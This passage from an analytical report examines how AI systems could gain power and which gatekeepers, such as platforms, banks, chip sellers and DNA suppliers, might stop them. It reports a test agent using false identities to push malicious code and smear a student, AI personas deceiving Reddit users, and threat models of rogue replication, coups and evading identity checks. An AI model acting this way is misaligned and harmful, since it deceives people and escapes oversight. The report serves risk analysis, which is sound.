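Participants in all these experiments were paid to take part, so the persuader didn't have to solve the hardest problem, which is getting an audience. Chen and colleagues point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most research has measured only acceptance.

Researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64. Even so, of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73, or fewer than 1%, wrote more than one message. The researchers estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 adults.

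They also estimate that AI costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. This comparison probably favours AI too much. It assumes that a chatbot works as well outside a survey as in one, but that an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its effect. The 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14 per cent. With the median, advertising would cost about $7 per voter by the same calculation. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a cautious figure for advertisements and may have overstated what chatbots can do. Newer models are more persuasive, but even one that was twice as effective would cost $24 to $37 per voter by this method.

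An agent that bought advertisements would need a way to pay for them, so a bank or an advertising platform could stop it. It would have more freedom if it could find people who were already looking for a conversation.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling anyone. They used dozens of accounts and checked the comments before posting them, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

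404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers used AI to post more than a thousand comments. The AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. It also tailored its arguments to users' Reddit posting histories, according to BGR.

The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI and automated accounts. The researchers contacted its moderators after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April 2025. Reddit then permanently banned the accounts used in the experiment. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's most senior lawyer, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds, while the researchers said its benefits outweighed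 the risks.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes a university statement that the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

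Without those results, the experiment is poor evidence of how persuasive the comments were, but better evidence of how easily AI can reach people. The researchers needed only free accounts to post comments on a well-moderated forum for four months. However, r/changemyview is an unusually easy place to start an argument, because its users invite others to challenge their views.

### False identities and a software maintainer

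In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It was trying to solve a challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given it on a simulated computer network. The agent needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

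SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then used another account to try to discredit him.

The agent used much the same inputs as on Reddit: computing power from the testers, accounts from GitHub, and attention from people who read proposed changes. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service and helped remove what the agent had left behind, but only after the attempt had failed. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

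The institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the tests within an hour. They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of this one effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the case. Its testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*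 (2026).

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the case shows that an agent can turn to deception to pursue an ordinary goal, though not that the agent was good at it. Still, the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

### From persuasion to power

There are good reasons to doubt that persuading people leads easily to power over events.

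Attention is scarce, as the Meta advertisements showed. The number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. A dull advertisement that reaches millions of people may therefore change more minds than brilliant conversations with a few thousand.

Each conversation in the experiments presented only one side, but people also hear opposing arguments in real life. In an election, the opposing campaign would reply, possibly with its own AI. The maintainer also heard a competing message when Demir, who had examined the code, gave a warning.

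People who change their minds may not act on their new views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults, in conversations averaging seven minutes, to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These are large effects, but the models and strategies that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

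The effect was much weaker when the task took some effort. Participants could raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI about the cause made only 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded from the analysis. A political movement needs people to turn up repeatedly, follow a plan and make real sacrifices, and none of these experiments required anything similar.

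These objections are strong against the idea that an AI could talk a whole country round. They are weaker in two situations.

An AI system can talk with someone privately and at length. A person who opens a chatbot has already given it their attention, and nobody else is there to object. If they return every day, the AI can renew an effect that would otherwise fade. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The people they studied were strangers to the AI, so the results can't show how persuasive an AI might become once someone trusted it. An agent might gain more by persuading a few people to act for it than by slightly changing the views of thousands.

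An AI agent could also try to persuade someone in a key position, such as a software maintainer, an official or an employee who controls access to a system. A single decision by such a person can have a large effect. Their job may also include reading requests from strangers, so the agent wouldn't have to compete for attention in the usual way. If each attempt to fool a maintainer had a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

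In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people warn one another and platforms close accounts. Organisations can also require a second person's approval. If each of two reviewers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being fooled, 100 attempts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The second reviewer would help much less if they trusted the first's judgement.

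The experiments are a poor guide to how likely such people are to be fooled. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from breaking a rule at work, and the one maintainer who faced this kind of pressure in the July tests turned the agent down.

### Platforms and AI companies as gatekeepers

An AI system trying to persuade people may not need a bank, but it usually needs a business to carry its messages. The table shows who could refuse to carry them for each way of reaching an audience.

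| Route to an audience | Who could refuse | Does the persuader have to pay for access? | Main difficulty for the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements inviting people to talk | The advertising platform, or a bank or payment firm | Yes | Very few people respond |
| Comments on a public forum | The forum's operator and moderators | No | They may recognise and ban the accounts |
| Conversations that people start with a chatbot | The company that runs the chatbot | No | The company controls the model and can change or withdraw it |
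| A direct approach to someone in a key position | The platform that carries the message, and the person | No | The person may be cautious or ask someone else |

Refusing an agent's payments would stop it from advertising and push it towards free channels, where it might reach fewer people. The operators of those channels have to recognise the agent by its behaviour. Stricter identity checks would help against dozens of false accounts, but not against stolen ones. Limiting the length and speed of messages removed AI's advantage over expert debaters, so it might also help here, but it would annoy people who type quickly or paste in prewritten text.

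AI companies could refuse to supply the arguments, but they currently have little reason to, because arguing for a political position is lawful and many customers have good reasons to want help with it. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots always agreed to argue the side they were given. A company that wanted to stop manipulation would also have to distinguish it from ordinary campaigning, the same difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor raise about persuasive emails. An agent running on its own copy of an open-weight model would not need the company's agreement, and the results with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the model would not have to be large.

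Relying on AI companies to police persuasion would also give those companies power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides in a political contest depended on the same few models, the companies behind them could sway the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

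## Authority and help that people give to an AI

An AI system can gain power from people who already want to help it, without having to persuade them. A government may put it in charge of a public task, an employer may let it approve payments, and an admirer may send it money. These people aren't selling anything, so a seller's right to refuse to deal with the AI doesn't prevent this help. The AI's gain depends on how much power they actually hand over and whether they can take it back.

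### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new government. He said it would make public tenders, in which companies compete for state contracts, "100 per cent free of corruption". Brussels Signal (2025) reported that ministries would gradually lose responsibility for choosing the winners. If that had happened, an AI would have decided which companies received public money.

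Diella had already been working since January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes government figures of 972,000 interactions by September and 36,000 documents that carried Diella's digital seal. The seal is the nearest thing to official authority that Diella is known to have used. But issuing a certificate to someone who is entitled to it involves very little discretion, far less than choosing between rival bidders can.

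In the decree appointing Rama, President Bajram Begaj also made him responsible "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted by the Manila Bulletin (2025). When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. A few days later, he approved a list of 16 cabinet members that did not include Diella. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

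The publicity gave a different impression. On 18 September the government played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Parliament then approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 (Fortune, 2025).

Even the plans for Diella left the final decision to people. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a system that would help draft the terms of a tender, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' documents. A human expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official. This review would be a much weaker safeguard if the expert approved nearly everything without reading it. The early stages would need particular care because whoever writes the eligibility criteria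 can sometimes decide who wins before anyone bids.

A year after the announcement, even this limited role was still mostly a plan. The head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the investigative network BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports her remarks and adds that Diella had no staff or budget of its own.

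The agency that built and runs Diella had meanwhile come under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the system for wrongdoing. Still, the case shows the weakness in the idea that an AI could make tenders incorruptible, because somebody has to run the AI, and a corrupt official who controlled its settings might influence many tenders at once.

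### Who answers for Diella

ABC Color writes that nobody in particular was made legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This is consistent with the decree, which covers setting up and running the system but does not settle who would have to answer to a company that unfairly lost a contract.

Albania's Constitutional Court has since partly answered this question. On 8 October 2026, it rejected a request from opposition members of parliament to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella, and it published its reasons a month later. The court found that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a cabinet member, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down those parts of the decrees,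 according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The opposition lost the case, but the ruling limits what any Albanian government can do with AI. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports the court's view that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body that legally holds the power remains accountable for everything done through the tool. The court also wants human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

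Rama now describes the project more cautiously. In November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, which would work alongside Diella on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it manually. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says the AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella manages a virtual file on each business. These clerical jobs are useful, and an AI that did them badly could harm a bidder, but they give it much less power than choosing the winners would. None of these accounts describes a tender that Diella decided.

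### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An AI system can also gain supporters without any official title. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users were upset, some because they preferred GPT-4o for creative writing and others because they had come to think of it as a friend or partner. They campaigned online under the slogan "#keep4o", and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users could have the model back.

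The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again and signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It said their feedback had influenced the personality of later models.

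The users organised the campaign themselves, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned it or was trying to stay in service. But the campaign shows that people may be willing to defend a model simply because they like talking to it, and that a company may listen to them. These customers pressed a business to keep an AI running, which is the opposite of what people hope for when they rely on businesses to refuse to help one.

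OpenAI could still decide whether GPT-4o kept running because the model's weights were on its own servers. If the same people had become attached to an open-weight model, any of them with a suitable computer could have kept a copy running, whatever its developer wanted. An open-weight model with only a few devoted supporters might therefore survive longer than a closed model with hundreds of thousands.

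### Truth Terminal and the people who hold accounts

Truth Terminal, an AI system that posts on the social media site X, got money from its admirers. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, created it. In the summer of 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across its posts, exchanged messages with it and gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That autumn somebody else launched a cryptocurrency inspired by its jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the currency, and strangers sent coins to a digital wallet associated with the AI. Within weeks its holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper.

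Andreessen knew he was giving money to an AI and apparently wanted to see what would happen. No bank had to approve the gift, because Bitcoin can pass directly from one wallet to another. But to spend Bitcoin, an AI will often need somebody to exchange it for ordinary money, sign a contract or open an account. Ayrey handled such matters for Truth Terminal and supervised what it posted, so it is hard to say how much of its success was the AI's own work.

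A willing helper like this can do most of the things for which a business would require a legal person.

| What the AI needs | What the helper can do | What the business sees | What could go wrong for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank account | Receive money in their own name | A genuine customer | The helper keeps the money |
| A rented server | Sign up and pay the bill | A genuine customer | The helper stops paying |
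| A contract | Sign it and accept liability | A person it can sue | The helper backs out |
| Ordinary money for cryptocurrency | Sell the coins through an exchange | A customer who has passed an identity check | The exchange asks where the coins came from |

The helper would pass a know-your-customer check but might still attract a bank's attention. Banks look for "money mules", people who move other people's money through their own accounts, and often ask customers where large sums came from. A helper who kept passing on money from strangers might look suspicious, but one who received an occasional gift and paid for a server probably wouldn't. A helper who told the bank everything might not be breaking any rule, since people are generally allowed to spend their own money as an AI suggests.

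The last column of the table shows the limits of this route. An AI generally can't own property, so the money legally belongs to the helper or to an organisation set up by people. If the helper loses interest, the AI can't go to court. It could try to keep the helper loyal, or find several helpers so that none of them is essential.

An AI with millions of users could find someone to open a bank account for it even if almost everyone would refuse, because it needs only one helper, but running a country takes the cooperation of a great many people.

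### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could let a small group of people seize power illegitimately without needing that cooperation.

1. People who want to take over a state have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry out policies, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse.
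2. AI systems may become able to do most of this work, including fighting, surveillance, administration and planning.
3. A small group may be able to control whom those systems obey.
4. The group could then take over the state even if most soldiers and officials opposed it.

History supports the first step. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The second step is a forecast, because today's AI systems can't replace an army or a civil service, and nobody knows when they will be able to.

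The third step is the most original, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could openly insist that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass it on as they helped build their successors. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons that its opponents couldn't match.

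In the first two cases, the plotters would mostly use positions they already held. A head of state usually commands the armed forces, and senior staff at an AI company already decide how it trains its models. To a supplier of military AI, the government would look like an ordinary customer. The supplier could refuse the contract, but the government might find another supplier or use its legal powers to pressure the company.

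People who give power to an AI can take it back only if somebody can enforce their decision. A parliament could remove a leader who misused military AI and order the armed forces to switch it off. But if the systems with the weapons obeyed only the leader, nobody could carry out parliament's lawful order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want safeguards in place before governments deploy such systems. They propose that military AI should obey the law rather than any individual, and that no single official should control a large share of it.

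Institutions also check one another. Armed forces have separate branches and can buy from different suppliers, and they would presumably test an AI system thoroughly before trusting it with weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that competition with a rival country could lead to rushed testing, and that a system with a well-hidden loyalty to plotters might pass anyway. The plotters might not need to control every system. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene. But those forces often held back because they expected the coup to succeed or had no strong objection to it. Plotters who controlled only a small part of an automated army couldn't count on the rest doing the same.

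AI could strengthen these checks as well as weaken them. Auditors could use it to look for secret loyalties, and a parliament could use it to monitor the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree, and recommend giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. They also hope most people will support such measures now, while nobody knows who would end up in control.

In this argument, people hold the power and use AI as a tool. But a successful coup of this kind would make it easier for an AI to take power later, because there would no longer be human soldiers and officials who could refuse its orders. A ruler who depended entirely on AI systems would have no one else to carry out orders if those systems stopped obeying.

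### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a similarly bleak outcome in which nobody plots to take power or breaks the law, and no AI has to seek power. Humanity instead loses control through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible to the person who makes them.

The argument's premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human participation is a large part of why these systems have served people's interests.

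They then suppose that AI becomes better or cheaper than people in almost every role. Employers, governments and media companies would all have reasons to use it, and those that didn't would fall behind. As these institutions needed people less, they would have less reason to look after people's interests. For example, a state that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits would depend much less on its citizens and might give them less attention.

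In the last step, a problem in one system spreads to the others. People might try to protect their jobs by voting for laws that limit automation. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against those laws and use AI to influence public opinion. Success would make them richer and harder to limit the next time. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose any real influence over their future, even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

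An employer who regretted replacing staff with AI could hire people again, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one who did this alone would lose out to competitors. They also argue that voters who elected a government to make other employers do the same would be relying on a state already under the same pressures. Companies and countries do sometimes agree on limits that would put each at too great a disadvantage if it acted alone, as they have with some pollutants. But they would have to act while people still had enough influence to insist on it.

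Oil-rich states are a partial test of the claim about revenue. Some governments that live on oil money rather than taxes give their citizens little say, which fits the claim. But Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a strong democracy, probably partly because it was already democratic when it found the oil. Good institutions can evidently survive a large change in where a state gets its money. The comparison is limited because Norway still needs its people to work as nurses, soldiers and judges, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which states don't need people for such work.

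Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to give an AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. That would be a good defence against a faulty system, but a weaker one against the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where owners hand over more and more decisions because the AI keeps doing well.

### Who can take the power back

When people give an AI authority or help, the gatekeepers are the voters, courts, employers and colleagues who can object to it or withdraw it. Some can act much faster than others.

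Voters are probably the slowest to act. Albanians elected their parliament in May 2025 and, on the normal four-year cycle, won't elect another until 2029. The Constitutional Court took until October 2026 to rule on decrees from September 2025. Diella wasn't awarding contracts during that time, but a system that was could have decided more than a year of tenders before the court explained who was responsible for them.

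An employer can cancel an AI's access within minutes if somebody realises there is a reason to. Colleagues are often in the best position to notice. A procurement officer may see that the AI keeps favouring one bidder, and an engineer may find something strange in how a company is training its model. They need to be able to report it to someone other than the person who benefits. People who help an AI privately may have no colleagues watching them, so it falls to their family and friends to ask questions.

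Taking power back from an AI also requires people who can do its work. Suppose a ministry let an AI run its tenders for ten years and gradually dismissed its human experts. It could still legally switch the AI off, but it would have nobody to judge the next set of bids, so it would have a strong reason to leave the AI running even after something had gone wrong. Keeping some experts employed and in practice would cost money every year and would look wasteful for as long as the AI worked well.

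## Buying chips and materials: where sellers still matter

An admirer can rent one server for an AI agent without attracting much attention, but would find it far harder to rent 10,000 of the most advanced chips. Stolen accounts and hijacked machines are also a poor source of computing power on that scale. The best argument for relying on sellers to limit AI agents' power is that an agent might do without them while it is small, but would have to buy from them to become very powerful.

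### METR's route to a large scale

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR examined this kind of growth in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an early statement of the problem. METR uses "rogue replication" to mean that AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and avoid shutdown.

The process starts when a model gets out of its developer's control, perhaps because someone steals or publishes its weights or because the model copies them out itself. Copies of the model then work without supervision and spend what they earn on computing power to run more copies, which earn more money. If the authorities can't find and stop the copies fast enough, their number becomes large.

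METR's main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud that tricks companies into paying money into the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from this fraud in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is only $145 million, but METR's estimate is plausible if many victims never report their losses. The 5 per cent share is an assumption, and human criminals, who can use the same AI models, would compete for the same victims.

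Agents would then have to use the money to buy hardware. METR recognised that agents might have trouble buying GPUs because they are not legal persons, but thought front companies could probably pass basic identity checks. Agents might also buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. METR estimated that such cards made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running AI.

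METR looked for an obstacle that would reliably stop rogue AI agents from replicating on a large scale and didn't find one. That finding is not a prediction that the agents would succeed, and Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed about how likely agents were to reach a large scale.

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the agents in this account buy their chips, though with stolen money. Each round of growth therefore gives a seller a chance to refuse them.

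They would also remain fairly small, with far less computing power than the leading AI companies. An H100 costs about $2.50 to $4 an hour to rent, according to Air and colleagues, so $200 million would rent roughly 5,700 to 9,100 of them for a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate manufacturers shipped over four years. Several thousand GPUs could still run a great many copies of a model, and those copies could do serious harm.

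### METR's later conclusions

In a later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR considered rogue replication very unlikely from any agents that OpenAI developed in the following six months, provided that progress stayed on trend. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This model's figure was about 2 hours 40 minutes, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was a little under 13 and a half hours. METR considered even that too low for an agent to acquire, maintain and defend the resources it would need. Such an agent would face police and fraud investigators trying to stop it, and earlier agents that did well on programming tests had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

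The forecast expired in April 2026. It also had weaknesses, because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and METR relied on company assurances that METR had not independently verified.

In its next assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

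This time the public report did not need the companies' approval, although any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. The result does not contradict the earlier one, because starting something small on an AI company's computers is much easier than surviving outside the company. An agent inside an AI company also does not need to buy chips, because the company has already bought them.

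### The dispute over paying for computing

Several researchers had argued about sellers a few months before METR's 2024 analysis. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) wrote that people were paying too little attention to AI that could copy itself and adapt, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. He reasoned that if a GPU costs $1 an hour, an agent that can steadily earn more can pay for itself and then for copies.

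Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments on the post. He thought such agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly resisting efforts to find them while trying to keep up with AI companies that had far more computing power. If they made their money from crime and then bought computing power legitimately, he thought the payments would be relatively easy to stop, even though the crime would be hard to stop. He added that a larger workforce of agents would be easier to detect and shut down.

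Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that legitimate computing didn't seem easy to lock down. Doing so would mean controlling who buys or rents machines with eight H100s each, an ordinary product with many sellers. Another participant said he had rented three of them the week before without any identity check.

Greenblatt guessed that a future leading model might take up 5 terabytes and need 8 to 12 such machines. At the prices above, renting them would cost about $160 to $380 an hour, or $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year, so the renter would look to a cloud company like a modest business customer.

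Wijk, who later co-wrote METR's analysis, also took part. He argued that many GPUs around the world are untracked and that agents could recruit people to buy on their behalf, so even a determined effort might not shut down all the agents. But he did not claim that they could get 5 per cent of the world's GPUs, and he thought governments and companies could keep them from getting most of the supply.

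Ngo and Wijk therefore disagreed less than it first appears. Refusing every small rental would be extremely difficult, because an agent needs only one careless seller, just as the spam shops needed only one careless bank when they switched. It is much more realistic to refuse very large orders, because few companies can supply thousands of connected GPUs, and they normally negotiate with the customer, agree a contract and want to know who will pay.

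### Tests of identity checks and earning money

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, treats getting past an identity check and obtaining computing power as separate tasks. This is useful because an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. The leading models at the time did well at choosing and setting up rented machines and at handling cryptocurrency, but all of them failed a simple simulated know-your-customer check.

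AISI concluded that these models would have serious trouble using traditional finance without human help. It also expected later models to do much better on the identity check, because image generation was improving quickly, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. An agent also doesn't always have to pass the check itself, since a willing helper can do it. The models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

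An agent that can pay in cryptocurrency may not need a bank, but it still needs a host. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI systems that would fund and extend their own operation. They set two conditions for such an agent to last:

expected income ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

rate of starting new copies > rate at which others shut copies down

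An agent that meets only the first condition can pay its bills, but its host can still turn it off. Qu and colleagues point out that some cloud and AI services already accept cryptocurrency. If banks refused to serve the agent, these sellers would therefore decide whether to do business with it.

There is little evidence that agents can reliably earn enough from honest work to cover their own costs. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Qu and colleagues report that a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may do better. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour costs $168 to $336 a week, so the blog might have paid for one at the low end of that range, with almost nothing left for other expenses. Fraud would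 probably pay better, which is why METR used it as its example.

### What hijacked machines supply poorly

An agent that can't buy computing power might try to steal it on a large scale. Whether this would work depends mainly on whether the agent needs it to run a model or to train one.

An agent can run a model too large for one machine by dividing it among several, each of which does part of the calculation and passes a fairly small result to the next. Wijk estimated that a model of about 10 terabytes could probably run on 20 eight-GPU machines joined by ordinary data-centre connections, although the chips would be idle most of the time. A worm might find machines like these in a research cluster, but if it infected the same number of GPUs spread across 160 offices, the connections between them would be much slower.

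Training requires far more communication because the chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters and have to share the adjustments with one another. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s and about 31 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. That comes to about 80 days if all the chips ran throughout.

Four things about that run would be very hard to get from hijacked machines.

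- **Chips in one place.** Few owners have 16,000 advanced GPUs in one cluster, and those who do have every reason to guard them.
- **Fast links.** One full set of adjustments for 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabyte a second would take more than 13 minutes, and Meta's chips completed a round every few seconds. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second it would take 18 hours.
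- **Steady electricity.** At 700 watts each, 16,000 H100s can draw about 11 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. Somebody receives the bill.
- **Months of undisturbed use.** Eighty days is eight times the 10-day median for detecting an intrusion. Meta also reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. Its staff could replace a broken part, but an intruder can't send anyone to the building.

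These figures are for a 2024 model, and leading companies now train on larger clusters. Money might be less of an obstacle than getting access to the machines. At $2.50 to $4 each, 31 million GPU-hours would cost roughly $78 million to $124 million, which the fraudsters in METR's scenario could afford. But they would need a company to rent them 16,000 connected GPUs for nearly three months, and any company they asked could refuse.

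Researchers are trying to make training less dependent on fast links. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 GPUs spread over three continents. The GPUs exchanged updates to the model much less often than usual. This is still far from training a frontier model on stolen machines, because INTELLECT-1 is about one-fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the owners had lent their GPUs willingly. But sellers of large clusters will matter less if this method keeps improving.

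Most of the harmful activities in the earlier cases need nothing on this scale.

| Activity | Chips needed | Fast links between machines? | Time needed | Would scattered hijacked machines do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people by text | One GPU, for a small model | No | Minutes per conversation | Yes |
| Breaking into other systems | One or more GPUs, depending on the model | Only if the model is very large | Hours or days | Yes, with a model that fits on one machine |
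| Giving a small model some extra training | One or a few GPUs | Usually not | Hours or days | Yes |
| Running a very large model | Dozens of GPUs | Fairly fast | As long as the agent works | Only if they are in the same data centre |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of GPUs | Yes | Months | No, with current methods |

An agent outside an AI company could therefore do a lot of harm with an existing model, but would struggle to build a better one. The leading companies keep improving their models, and defenders can use them, so an agent with an old model would probably find its targets harder to attack each year, unless someone published a newer model that it could download.

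An agent inside an AI company is the main exception, because it already runs on machines with chips, fast links and electricity, and staff expect those machines to be busy for months.

### Synthetic DNA as a physical input

Some harmful activities need a material that no computer can supply, such as synthetic DNA. Laboratories use synthetic DNA for ordinary research, including vaccine development. A scientist sends a company the sequence of chemical letters they need, and the company makes and ships the DNA. Governments worry that someone could use the same service to help make a dangerous virus or toxin. AI could increase this risk by giving expert advice to people who lack training.

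Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a good reason to want it. If an order raises concerns, an expert reviews it and may question the customer or refuse the order.

A DNA supplier can spot a dangerous purchase more easily than most other businesses an agent might use. The order shows which sequence the customer wants, whereas a cloud company that rents out a GPU learns almost nothing about what it will be used for. Checking the sequence can catch a dangerous order even if an intruder places it through a respectable university's stolen account.

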